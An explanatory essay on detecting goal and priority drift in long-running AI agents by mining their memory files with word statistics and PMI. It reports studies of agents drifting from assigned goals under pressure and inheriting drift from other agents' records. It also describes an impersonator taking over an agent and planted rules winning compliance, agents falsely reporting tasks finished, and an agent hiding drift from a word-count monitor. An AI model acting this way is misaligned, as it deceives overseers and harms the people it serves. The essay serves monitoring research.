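# Text mining an AI agent's memory files to detect drift in its goals and priorities

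## Agent memory, goals and what counts as drift

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as words. It might send an email, edit a file or search the web, then use the result to choose its next action. A long-running agent does this for weeks or months on behalf of the same person or business. The language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent writes notes to files, called its memory store, and reads them back later.

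Text mining means finding patterns in text by counting and comparing words. Simple text mining of an agent's memory store could in principle give warning that its goals or priorities have begun to shift, but direct tests are scarce. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) tested whether statistics of a memory store give early warning of falling accuracy, rather than shifting goals. Even for accuracy, they knew of no earlier published work that had followed such statistics through a single run.

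### How a long-running agent keeps its notes

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, is a convenient example because it stores its memory in plain text files that its owner can read. The owner talks to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar app. The agent also works unprompted. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, describes wake-up calls about every thirty minutes, when an agent checks email, looks over the calendar or does maintenance. The agent has to write down anything it learns at these times because, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is on the disk and "there is no hidden state."

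OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files and their purposes. The main ones are these:

| File | Contents | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including rules and priorities | Every session |
| SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md | Persona, tone and boundaries; the agent's name and style | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's stable preferences and current projects, as short directives | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
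| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | Every private session with the user |
| memory/YYYY-MM-DD.md | Running notes, one file per day | The last two days' notes when a fresh session opens; otherwise when the agent looks them up |

The dated notes form the daily log. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026), which examines the traces that OpenClaw leaves on a disk, describes this log as append-only, meaning that new lines go at the end and old ones stay unchanged. The agent condenses whatever seems worth keeping into a long-term file, MEMORY.md, which it rewrites freely. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, which contains the default instructions for a new agent, includes instructions to keep this file a "curated summary, not raw logs" and to remove outdated entries.

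A background process also edits the long-term file. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a routine that runs by default at 3 a.m. every night. It scores recent notes on six signals, including how relevant a note was when the agent searched its memory (30% of the score), how many short-term signals the note had gathered (24%) and how many different searches found it (15%). A language model then decides whether to add each note that passes the thresholds, merge it with an existing entry or use it to replace one. A word can therefore become common in the long-term file because the agent keeps looking it up, whatever its priorities are. The software rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the earlier entries, but removing a quarter every night would still leave only about 13% of the original entries after a week.

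The two kinds of file also differ in how much they influence the agent. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the prompt (the text the model receives each time it runs) includes the long-term file on every turn, up to a default limit of 12,000 characters per file as of May 2026. Most daily notes reach the model only if it searches for them. The long-term file therefore records what the agent has done and also influences what it does next.

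### Goal drift and priority drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as "an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time". They take a behavioural view of goals, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, ascribing goals to a system is useful when it helps to predict the system's behaviour, and doing so implies no claim about inner states. An agent's goal is then whatever objective best accounts for its choices, even if its notes contain a line such as "the customer comes first" that those choices contradict.

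On its own, the definition is too broad. It counts as drift both an agent that strays for an hour and recovers, and one that drops its old objective because its owner set a new one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) faced both cases when designing the experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They scored the agent's present state instead of its accumulated history, so an agent that recovered could return to a score of zero. In one test, they also replaced the goal in the agent's instructions partway through, and counted continuing to pursue the old goal as the failure.

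Goal drift is a lasting, unauthorised change in what an agent pursues, away from the goal its owner gave it. Priority drift is a lasting, unauthorised change in the weight an agent gives to goals it still holds. "Lasting" has no natural threshold, so whoever monitors the agent has to choose one, such as three weeks in a row, and should do so before looking at the data.

There is no sharp line between a change in goals and a change in priorities. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task, for instance when an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found the key information. It is partly a matter of description whether such an agent has acquired a new goal or gives too much weight to an old one. Arike and colleagues are concerned with a more permanent version, intrinsification, in which a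 system adopts a means, such as making money, as an end in itself.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) divides drift differently, into cases where an agent abandons its goal and cases where it keeps the goal but loses track of which object the goal is about. Only abandonment counts as drift under the definition above. An agent that sends the right refund to the wrong customer has made a mistake, but its goal is still to send refunds.

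### A shop assistant whose notes fill with sales

Four changes other than drift can leave similar traces in a memory store. An authorised person may give the agent a new assignment. The same job may bring in material on a different topic. Facts in the notes may become outdated, so that the agent pursues its old goal using wrong information. Repeated summarising may remove detail until the notes give an unbalanced picture of work that has not changed.

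In an invented example, the owner of an online bicycle shop runs an agent whose AGENTS.md contains the rule that customer service comes before sales. The agent must answer every complaint, return and repair question before it writes to anybody about an offer. At the start of March, the agent's long-term memory file has 50 entries, 40 on service and 10 on sales. At the end of April it still has 50, but 15 are on service and 35 on sales. At least four explanations fit these figures.

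Perhaps the owner wrote to the agent on 20 March that the winter stock had to go by the end of April and that sales came first until then. The agent is right to follow this new assignment. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes similar lasting written mandates, with a scope, triggers and rules on when to consult the owner. However, only the owner's message, not the agent's note about it, proves that the change was authorised. Even AGENTS.md is weak proof, because the default template encourages the agent to update that file when it learns a lesson, and a drifting agent could rewrite its own priorities there. An owner who wants a firm reference needs a copy of the mandate that the agent cannot edit. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes telling drift from a legitimate update as an open problem, and software that can do so by itself is some way off.

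Suppose the agent still puts sales first in May, after the clearance has ended. If its long-term file still lists the clearance as running, the agent is acting on a stale fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 400 scenarios in which new evidence invalidates something in memory, and found that models often accept an outdated assumption when a user's question contains it. The owner can both correct the stale fact and test for drift by telling the agent that the clearance is over. If the agent goes back to putting service first, its priorities were intact. If it keeps putting sales first week after week, it has drifted, because a temporary means has become a standing priority.

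Or perhaps the owner gave no such order, but spring came, people wanted bicycles, and most incoming messages asked about prices and discounts. In that case, the agent writes about sales because its customers do, and it still answers every complaint first. The inbox will show whether customers' questions explain the entries: if seven in ten messages concern offers, then 35 entries out of 50 is what faithful service to those customers would produce.

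Summarising can produce the same figures even when the shop's business hasn't changed. Suppose the nightly routine merges 30 entries on individual repairs and returns into 5 general ones, but leaves ordinary sales notes, each with its own product and price, unmerged until there are 35. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "information smoothing" for the loss of unusual events during summarising. Summarising can also change meaning. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food but is recorded, after a few rewrites, as loving very spicy food.

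Repeatedly rewriting memories can do harm even when the agent's goal stays the same. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite its lessons after each of 19 puzzles that it could solve without any memory. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of them. In the shop example, checking the daily log would resolve the matter. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that a detail dropped from a summary can be recovered if the memory store keeps raw copies.

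Still, lost detail can be hard to distinguish from drift. A note that a discount pleased one customer after a late delivery may become "customers want discounts", which the agent reads in its prompt every day. Only the record is wrong as long as the agent handles complaints as before. If it starts sending discount codes instead of repairs and the change lasts, that counts as drift, even though bad summarising caused it. Lam and colleagues trace goal drift to biases that build up in memory.

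Finally, the agent may have begun to put sales first. Menon and colleagues offer a way to measure this. In their simulated emergency room, an agent had to rank patients by a given rule. The researchers counted the pairs of patients in the wrong order and divided by the number of pairs that could have been wrong. Suppose three complaints and four sales leads are waiting in the shop. Each complaint should come before each lead, which makes 12 pairs. The agent answers two leads, then the three complaints, then the other two leads. Six pairs are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.5.

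If the agent ranks customers below sales on one morning, that is little evidence of drift. If it does so for several weeks, and neither an order from the owner nor an outdated fact explains it, that is priority drift, because the agent still serves customers. It would be goal drift if the agent stopped answering complaints altogether or refused valid refunds to protect revenue.

### The argument for monitoring

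The owner of one shop can settle these questions by reading the messages. Someone responsible for several hundred agents has too many messages to read and would like a program to point out the few agents whose files deserve a look. Word statistics are appealing here because an ordinary laptop can count the words in months of notes within seconds, with no fees to a model provider.

The method also doesn't need access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which makers of commercial models usually keep private. Those makers withhold much of the model's reasoning too. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries of it with an encrypted record, whereas the memory files are readable on the owner's disk.

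The records also exist already. The daily log's file names include dates, and OpenClaw recommends keeping the whole workspace in git, a program that stores successive versions of files. New workspaces use git automatically if it is installed. An operator who begins to worry in June may be able to see what the long-term file looked like in March, if someone or the agent saved versions along the way.

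Whether any of this would reveal drift depends on four premises:

1. An agent's priorities affect what it writes in its memory store.
2. A shift in those priorities changes the statistics of the words there.
3. The change is large enough to detect in the amount of text available.
4. An observer can tell it apart from changes with harmless causes.

OpenClaw's template asks the agent to record decisions, context and "things to remember", so the agent must judge what to include. Premise 1 holds if its priorities influence that judgement. Premise 2, about language, could fail if the shop assistant put sales first but kept writing "helped twelve customers today", because the word counts would not change. Premise 3 depends on the quantity of text. An agent that writes 300 words a day produces about 9,000 in a month, and an informative pair of words, such as "refund" and "urgent", may occur together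 only a handful of times in that text. Premise 4 faces the problem that all four stories lead to the same figures, 15 and 35.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, and strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a 41% chance. How much premise 4 requires depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm only prompts the owner to read a week of logs, mistaking a spring sale for drift wastes half an hour, but if it shuts the agent down, the same mistake closes the shop's help desk in its busiest season.

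## Whether an agent's notes reflect its goals

The case for monitoring an agent's words depends on its priorities affecting what it writes. Testing this requires a measure of priorities that doesn't rely on the agent's account of them. The best available measure comes from a simulated stock market, where researchers can see what an agent does with money.

### Drift measured in trades

Arike and colleagues made each agent a portfolio manager at an invented firm, Apex Capital. Its standing instructions, or system prompt, told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The two goals called for buying different shares. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the agent read prices and news and then bought or sold. The researchers chose this setting partly because they could score trades automatically, without relying on models' accounts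 of their own motives.

The agents then faced tests meant to draw them away from their goals. Some received emails from unhappy investors and articles about rivals' success, but never a direct order to change goals. Appeals that framed the change as helping somebody, such as a struggling pension fund, worked better than blunt demands. Other agents had to pursue the opposite goal for a while as a means to their real one, then recognize when to switch back.

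The main drift score compares a run with a baseline run without pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its available money into the right shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. A separate score measures inaction, the agent's failure to sell the shares left over from the temporary goal.

The four models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a plain instruction to maximise profit, they ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure, and with one to minimise emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding sentences that stressed the agent had only one goal reduced drift significantly in every case, but most agents still drifted after a period of pursuing the opposite goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after doing so for 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs.

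At the end of each run in the hardest setting, the researchers also asked the agent what goal it was following. A second language model classified each answer as the original goal, the competing goal or a mixture of the two. The stated goals matched the agents' trades well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, GPT-4o named one less often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs.

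This is encouraging for reading priorities from text, but it compares four models rather than one agent at different times. The agents were also answering a direct question about their goal, whereas an agent writes the notes in its memory store without being asked about its goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent's record

Menon and colleagues repeated the stock market simulation with GPT-4o mini and seven newer models or variants, the latest from late 2025. Over 30 quarters of pressure, with profit as the goal, only GPT-4o mini drifted. The others showed zero drift apart from small fluctuations.

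The researchers then put the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted into the other models' context, the text a model uses to choose its next action. Each model continued the run for ten more quarters, with the original goal still in its instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, took on the drift and generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal of cutting emissions, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

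Most of the models that failed this harder test had identified the right goal. They put each quarter's new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental shares bought earlier, despite instructions to use the whole budget. A monitor that read only their statements of purpose would have found nothing wrong. So stated goals do not always match trades as well as Arike and colleagues found.

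An agent's own past can have the same effect as another agent's. The goal changed partway through from profit to cutting emissions, but the record of 15 quarters of trades stayed in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to take up the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

These results suggest that stored text can cause drift as well as record it. Suppose the bicycle shop's assistant spends a session chasing sales and fills its long-term file with notes about discounts. It begins the next session by reading that file, much as the newer models began by reading GPT-4o mini's trades. It may then keep chasing sales and add more notes about discounts.

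To study why agents might do this, Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these replies the agent's context held, the more it drifted. Filler of equal length without example replies had much less effect. These results fit better with an agent copying its past behavior than with one losing track of an instruction far back in the text. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

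None of these experiments used memory files. The models read long transcripts full of trades, whereas a long-term file is a few pages of summary. The file offers fewer examples to copy, but it can state a policy outright, such as "offers first, repairs when there is time", and nobody knows which influences a model more. The setting also matters. In the simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths pushed them towards treating the sickest. When models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had been under this pressure for a while, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a portfolio.

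If notes do steer behaviour, they may change before the agent's conduct does, which would help a monitor. But strange notes would then be weak evidence about the agent that wrote them, because their content may have come from a web page, another agent, or an older model that the owner has since replaced. Menon and colleagues advise operators to watch agents' contexts closely, especially where several agents work on one long task.

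### What thirteen agents wrote and did on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) at MIT made the most detailed comparison of agents' notes with their actions. They put 13 copies of an agent named Eko on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each copy ran on Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours. The instructions described the agents as curious and easily bored but set no task.

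Every hour, the software ended the agent's session and reset the island, so that only the agent's own files survived. Five minutes before each reset, it prompted the agent to update them. One file was a log of events, which the agent could add to but not edit. The other held knowledge and techniques, and the agent could rewrite it freely. OpenClaw similarly divides memory into a daily log and a long-term file. The researchers also kept a full record of positions, actions and transcripts, so they could check what the agents had written.

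The memory files were accurate on the large points that were checked. Eight agents wrote that they had climbed the Spire, the island's highest point, and the recordings show eight agents reaching it. Twelve agents described how to get onto raised platforms by combining a jump with a move. Agent 12 did not, and it never got onto a platform in 30 hours. It spent most of its time laying out figures on the ground, such as a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

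Agent 12 also recorded a false belief in its file. It marked as "verified" the claim that a jump lifts the body by only about two centimetres, and advised against wasting time on climbing. Other agents climbed by jumping repeatedly. Though wrong, the note was an excellent guide to what Agent 12 would do, which made it useful for monitoring behaviour. But it can't show whether the agent wanted to climb. Someone who saw the word "climb" disappear from the agent's later notes might conclude that its interests had changed, when it had only made a mistake about jumping.

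The agents also sometimes misrecorded their own actions. Agent 10 logged ten perfect cycles of juggling two blocks and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried 50 cycles and finished in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. Its program was grabbing most of the blocks back just after releasing them. The agent noticed, cancelled its record and tried again with stricter criteria, but the mistaken entry had to stay in the log under its rules.

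To test whether the notes affected later behaviour, the researchers erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' files, then gave the agents set tasks.

| Agent | What the researchers erased | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock hard produces new blocks | It built two five-block towers on average instead of six; its scores on the other three tasks did not change |
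| 7 | A false belief that blocks stack reliably only when thrown, not placed | It built significantly taller towers |
| 1 | Throwing in mid-jump sends a block much higher | It took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but got more objects onto the Spire in a separate task |

Each edited agent and an unedited copy of it had five one-hour attempts at every task. The experiment used only three agents, chosen by hand, so it can't show how often a note matters this much. But the edited and unedited copies ran on the same model, so the text must have made the difference. Across the whole group, agents with 30 hours of notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, against 3.5 for agents with blank files. Notes could also hurt, as two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any novice's.

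All of this concerns knowledge and skills. The agents had no assigned goal to drift from, and the researchers did not edit any goals. To test directly whether notes reflect goals, researchers could give otherwise identical agents different priorities, let them write for several weeks and check whether their notes differed. The closest example on the island is Agent 12. In 25 sessions in a row, it read its list of finished figures when it woke, thought of a missing shape and built it. The file recorded an aim the agent had chosen itself and also helped sustain that aim.

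### A memory file before and after a takeover

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make Bau Lab's OpenClaw agents fail. One researcher changed whom an agent named Ash served by posing as its owner. Ash accepted the claim, took a new name, rewrote its files on the researcher's instructions and handed over administrative access.

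*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (Agents of Chaos, 2026), an interactive page about the same study, lists three full versions of Ash's long-term file from around that time. One dates from 4 February, a week before the attack. The agent wrote the other two during the attack, ten minutes apart. By the last version, the agent's name was Amber, and the outsider still controlled the file's contents.

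A program that compares two versions of a file line by line, as git does, would have shown the new name at once, so catching a change like this doesn't require word statistics. There would also have been little to read, since the three agents on the page wrote to their long-term files 71 times in 22 days, or about once per agent per day. Word statistics are more useful when a file changes through hundreds of small edits that each look reasonable.

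The agent went back to being Ash in a later session, but the page records no rewrite of the long-term file in that session. Unless a smaller edit went unrecorded, the file still described Amber after the agent had recovered, and a monitor reading the file would have kept reporting drift.

In another case, an outsider persuaded Ash to keep a link in its memory file to a shared document of rules, which the outsider could keep editing. Ash at first refused about half of the harmful instructions that appeared there, but eventually complied with all of them after the outsider reworded them. Because the link stayed the same throughout, comparing versions of the memory file would have revealed the day the link appeared, but none of the later changes to the rules.

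Shapira and colleagues also describe several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. An agent's note that a refund was sent is therefore only weak evidence that the customer has the money.

### People's values and the words they use

Psychologists have much more data on how writing relates to priorities, though it comes from people. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for at least six more about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire in which they rated 57 items as guiding principles. Their ratings gave scores for ten broad values, such as security, achievement and tradition. A program then grouped words that tended to occur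 together, and found 16 themes in the essays on values and 27 in the essays on behaviour. Each person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

The themes in people's essays were only weakly related to their values as measured by the questionnaire. Those who used more religious words tended to score higher on tradition, and those who wrote about honesty scored a little higher on benevolence. Most pairs of themes and values showed no notable link. The links that did appear typically explained 1% to 4% of the differences between people, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

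The essays were more closely linked to behaviour than the questionnaire was. Themes in the essays on values had correlations of at least 0.1 with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, compared with only 6 for the questionnaire. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with 767 people, chance should produce a correlation that large in only about two of the 432 possible pairs of themes.

A more serious worry is that both essays may reflect the same writing habits. Someone who likes to write about family will probably do so in both, whatever they did that week, and nobody observed what the participants did. Boyd and colleagues found a similar pattern among 130,828 Facebook users, but the words about values and the words about behaviour came from the same status updates.

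A score can be based on very little text. One participant had an average questionnaire score for achievement, but words about work made up 4.76% of their essay, more than four times the usual share. The essay was about 84 words long, so 4.76% was four words.

In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues instead fixed the list of words in advance. Experts assigned words to the ten values, and the researchers kept the 1,068 that also tended to occur together in real texts. They assumed that people refer more often to the values they care about, whether positively or negatively, so both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security.

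For seven of the ten values, people's scores on this dictionary correlated with their questionnaire answers at between 0.1 and 0.4. These correlations are small in practical terms. If both scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.2, then for two people picked at random, the one who writes more about a value also rates it higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.4, the figure is 63%.

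The steadiness of one writer's scores matters even more for detecting change. Ponizovskiy and colleagues had posts from 1,235 bloggers in both 2003 and 2004, typically about eight months apart. The average correlation between a blogger's earlier and later scores was 0.52. It fell to 0.32 after they adjusted for how much each person used value words in general, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition. So many people are unlikely to have rearranged their values in eight months, so much of the change in scores probably came from what they happened to be writing about. An agent whose priorities stayed the same could show the same kind of change.

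These studies compared people with one another. None tested whether a person whose values change also begins to use different words, and a measure can distinguish between people tolerably well while missing changes within one person. Changes in values might be easier to detect in an agent's notes than in a blog, because the same model writes all the notes about the same job. They might also be harder to detect, because an agent does not keep notes to express itself.

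### Objections to reading goals from notes

Ponizovskiy and colleagues chose texts in which people express themselves, such as blogs and fiction. They warn that a text's purpose and audience affect the values that appear in it. An agent's notes have a practical purpose. The template for Eko's knowledge file included instructions to write for a future self who would arrive "cold", to keep only what would last, and to judge a memory by whether it prevented repeated mistakes. An agent that follows such instructions will write most about whatever gives it trouble. If the shop's refund form breaks every other day while sales run smoothly, the agent will write more about refunds than sales, even if it puts sales first.

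An agent's priorities should affect which notes it takes, even under a strict template, because a note can only be useful for some purpose. An agent trying to sell bicycles has a reason to record which customers respond to discounts, while one trying to settle complaints has a reason to record which courier loses parcels. No study has measured how strong this effect is. If people who write freely produce correlations of 0.1 to 0.4, it would be unwise to expect much more from an agent's working notes.

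A goal that the agent pursues every day may hardly appear in its notes. The shop assistant already reads in AGENTS.md every session that service comes first, so it doesn't need to write this down again. It also learns nothing from a complaint that it settles in the usual way. As it gets better at handling complaints, it may write about them less often.

An agent that neglects a goal may also stop mentioning it in its notes. Arike and colleagues found that agents drifted more through inaction (failing to sell the wrong shares) than through action (buying them). An assistant that stops answering complaints is unlikely to write "left four complaints unanswered" in its log. Word counts can't distinguish neglect from competent work that goes unmentioned, but a record that the agent doesn't write can. If the help desk's own system lists 40 complaints in April and 40 replies, the lack of any mention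 in the notes is harmless.

Frequency is also a poor measure of importance because some words are more common than others. *What does ChatGPT return about human values? (2023)* draws on a large collection of English text in which the median word for achievement occurs about 17.9 million times and the median word for hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, about 3.8 million times. Raw counts would therefore make nearly everyone seem to value achievement far more than pleasure. Comparing an agent's notes with its own earlier notes largely solves this problem, since the same words are common in both.

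A sudden burst of writing can distort word counts. Agents of Chaos reports that an agent named Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, without any researcher asking for it. An agent that writes 300 words of notes a day would take 43 days to write as much about everything else. The analysis might reflect a lasting interest, or it might have been a single project that Ash never returned to. Counting the days on which a subject comes up, instead of the words spent on it, would keep one long document from dominating the results.

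Finally, anyone or anything that can write to the memory store can shape its statistics, including outsiders, other agents, software such as OpenClaw's nightly routine, and the agent itself. In early trials of the island experiment, before Cloos and colleagues isolated the agents properly, some agents worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began to write notes about what it was testing. Such an agent might also work out that somebody was counting its words. The shop assistant, for example, could hide a change in its priorities simply by mentioning customers as often as before.

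Version histories are a better defence against outsiders than word statistics. Neither helps much against an agent that conceals its priorities, so the owner has to look at the refunds it paid and the emails it sent. But an agent can drift without concealing it. Arike and colleagues studied unintended drift, and GPT-4o mini, the model that drifted most after pursuing a temporary goal, openly named the wrong goal in most runs when they asked. Word statistics are most likely to detect drift in an agent like that. Planted text is also worth finding, even if it reveals nothing about the agent's present priorities, because the agent will read it in its next session and may act on it.

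## Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

The bicycle shop's assistant might mention complaints as often in April as in March but describe them differently. Its notes might call complaints urgent in March and something to fit in after the day's offers in April. Counting pairs of words could reveal this change, which counting single words would miss.

Two words co-occur when both appear in the same counting unit, such as a line, a paragraph or a day's notes. A raw count of co-occurrences mostly reflects which words are common, because a word that appears in nearly every paragraph will co-occur with nearly everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the actual count and the count expected if the two words were unrelated. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, a textbook chapter on Stanford University's website, credits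 the measure to a 1961 work by Fano. Church and Hanks (1990) applied it to associations between words in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the same ratio, without the logarithm, to look for side effects that people report unusually often with a particular drug (Williams, 2022, *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*).

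### Calculating PMI

Suppose the shop assistant writes 100 paragraphs in a month. "Refund" appears in 20 of them, "urgent" in 10, and both words in 8.

| | With "urgent" | Without "urgent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "refund" | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Without "refund" | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

"Urgent" appears in 10% of all paragraphs. If it had nothing to do with refunds, it would also appear in about 10% of the paragraphs that mention them, which is two. The notes contain eight, or four times as many. PMI is the logarithm of that ratio, usually to base 2:

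PMI = log2(n_xy × N / (n_x × n_y)) = log2(8 × 100 / (20 × 10)) = log2(4) = 2

Here n_xy is the number of units that contain both words, n_x and n_y are the numbers containing each word, and N is the total number of units. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict. Each additional point doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence, so a PMI of −1 means they appear together half as often as expected.

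If the next month's notes also have 20 paragraphs with "refund" and 10 with "urgent", but only 2 with both, the PMI falls from 2 to 0. Both words are as common as before, but the assistant no longer writes about refunds as especially urgent, which its owner might want to know. PMI doesn't show why this changed. It can also mislead, because a note that "refunds are no longer urgent" adds to the count of co-occurrences just as "this refund is urgent" does.

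### How the counting unit changes the answer

*Normalized Web Distance and Word Similarity* (2009) points out that "together" can mean on the same page or within a certain number of words. Whoever does the counting has to choose, and the choice can matter more than anything in the text. Here is the same invented month of notes, counted in three ways:

| Counting unit | Units | With "refund" | With "urgent" | With both | PMI |
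|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 300 | 22 | 11 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Paragraph | 100 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Day | 20 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.32 |

Counting co-occurrence by line gives a lower PMI than counting by paragraph because the assistant tends to put the refund on one line and its urgency on the next. Counting by day also gives a low PMI, because the assistant mentions refunds on 16 days out of 20, so almost anything else it writes about will share a day with them.

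Two words can't share more units than either of them appears in, so n_xy is at most n_y, and the PMI is at most log2(N / n_x). The highest day-level PMI that "refund" could have with any word in these notes is therefore log2(20/16), or 0.32. A topic that appears on 26 days out of 31 can't have a day-level PMI above log2(31/26), or 0.25, with anything.

PMI also has a lower limit. If a second topic appears on 27 of the 31 days, the two must share at least 22 days, and their PMI must lie between −0.04 and 0.20 whatever the agent writes. Counting by day therefore works badly for topics that come up nearly every day, which may well include an agent's main goals.

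### Rare words and two variants of PMI

PMI also depends on how common the words are. Williams shows this by holding constant the odds ratio, a measure of association that does not change when words become more or less common. In the table of refunds above, the odds ratio is 8 × 78 divided by 12 × 2, or 26. With an odds ratio of 16, the PMI is 0.68 if each word appears in half of the units, but 3.64 if each appears in one unit in a hundred. So if the shop assistant wrote less about refunds and urgency, the PMI between them could rise even if the odds ratio stayed the same. Collecting more text would not remove this effect, and small counts add further error.

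Positive PMI, a common variant, replaces every negative value with zero. *Semantic Composition and Decomposition* (2014) gives the usual reason: negative values have not proved useful in computer models of word meaning. The change also removes the minus infinity that PMI gives two words that never co-occur. But a monitor that used positive PMI could not detect when two topics that had co-occurred about as often as chance predicts began to co-occur less often, because both states score zero.

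Normalised PMI divides the PMI by −log2(n_xy / N), so it runs from −1, for words that never appear together, to +1, for words that only appear together. For "refund" and "urgent" in the worked table, it is 0.55. Normalising makes common and rare pairs easier to compare, but the score still depends on how common the words are. In Williams's example, the normalised PMI falls from 0.51 to 0.38 as the words become rarer, while the ordinary PMI rises.

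### An agent that mapped its own memory

*Selective Forgetting in an Artificial Memory System* (Clavis, 2026) appears to be the only public example of an agent applying PMI to its own memory store. Clavis is an AI agent that runs on a 2014 MacBook Pro with a failed battery, so any power cut shuts it down. It ran for 9.3% of the 31-day study and restarted 2.5 times a day.

Its files follow the same pattern as OpenClaw's, with a daily log and a long-term file named MEMORY.md. Another of its articles, *What I Found When I Analyzed My Own Memory*, describes how it condensed 20,773 words of logs from the first 21 days into 891 words. The agent chose ten topics to track: family, identity, memory, constraints (mostly the limits of its old hardware), monetization, content, infrastructure, automation, research and architecture.

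For *Constraints Don't Limit Me*, Clavis wrote a program to find which of these topics appeared in the same paragraph, and calculated a PMI for each pair. Constraints had the strongest links, at 0.924 with family and 0.917 with memory. Monetization had a PMI of −0.462 with identity. The agent concluded that constraints were the centre of its identity, and that monetization "actively repels" from it. It even concluded that it would not compromise its identity for income.

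Its other measure was a score from 0 to 1 for how firmly a topic had settled into the long-term file, which it named consolidation depth. *The Ironic Forgetting* lists the five features behind the score:

- a section of its own in the file
- an explicit instruction to preserve it
- concrete details, such as names or links
- a place in a story or a chain of causes
- a specific date

Family and identity had all five features and scored 0.98 and 0.96. Memory had three and scored 0.64, and infrastructure had only concrete details and scored 0.17. Clavis took these figures as evidence of its values. It noted that family and memory came up about equally often in the daily log (191 and 187 times), so frequency alone could not explain the gap between their scores.

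That last observation is reasonable and a good argument for looking at more than word counts. The interpretation of both measures is much weaker.

### What the PMI figures can support

Clavis published one set of PMIs after 21 days and another after 31. Some of them changed a good deal:

| Pair | 21 days | 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and family | 0.924 | 0.619 |
| Constraints and memory | 0.917 | 0.746 |
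| Architecture and memory | 0.751 | 0.702 |
| Monetization and identity | −0.462 | −0.462 |

The later map can't be based on whole-day counts, so a switch to that unit doesn't explain the differences. It gives 139 co-occurrences for content and automation, but there were only 31 days. Family appeared on 26 of those days, so its PMI with constraints, counted by day, could not have exceeded 0.25. Like the earlier map, the later one must use a smaller unit, presumably the paragraph.

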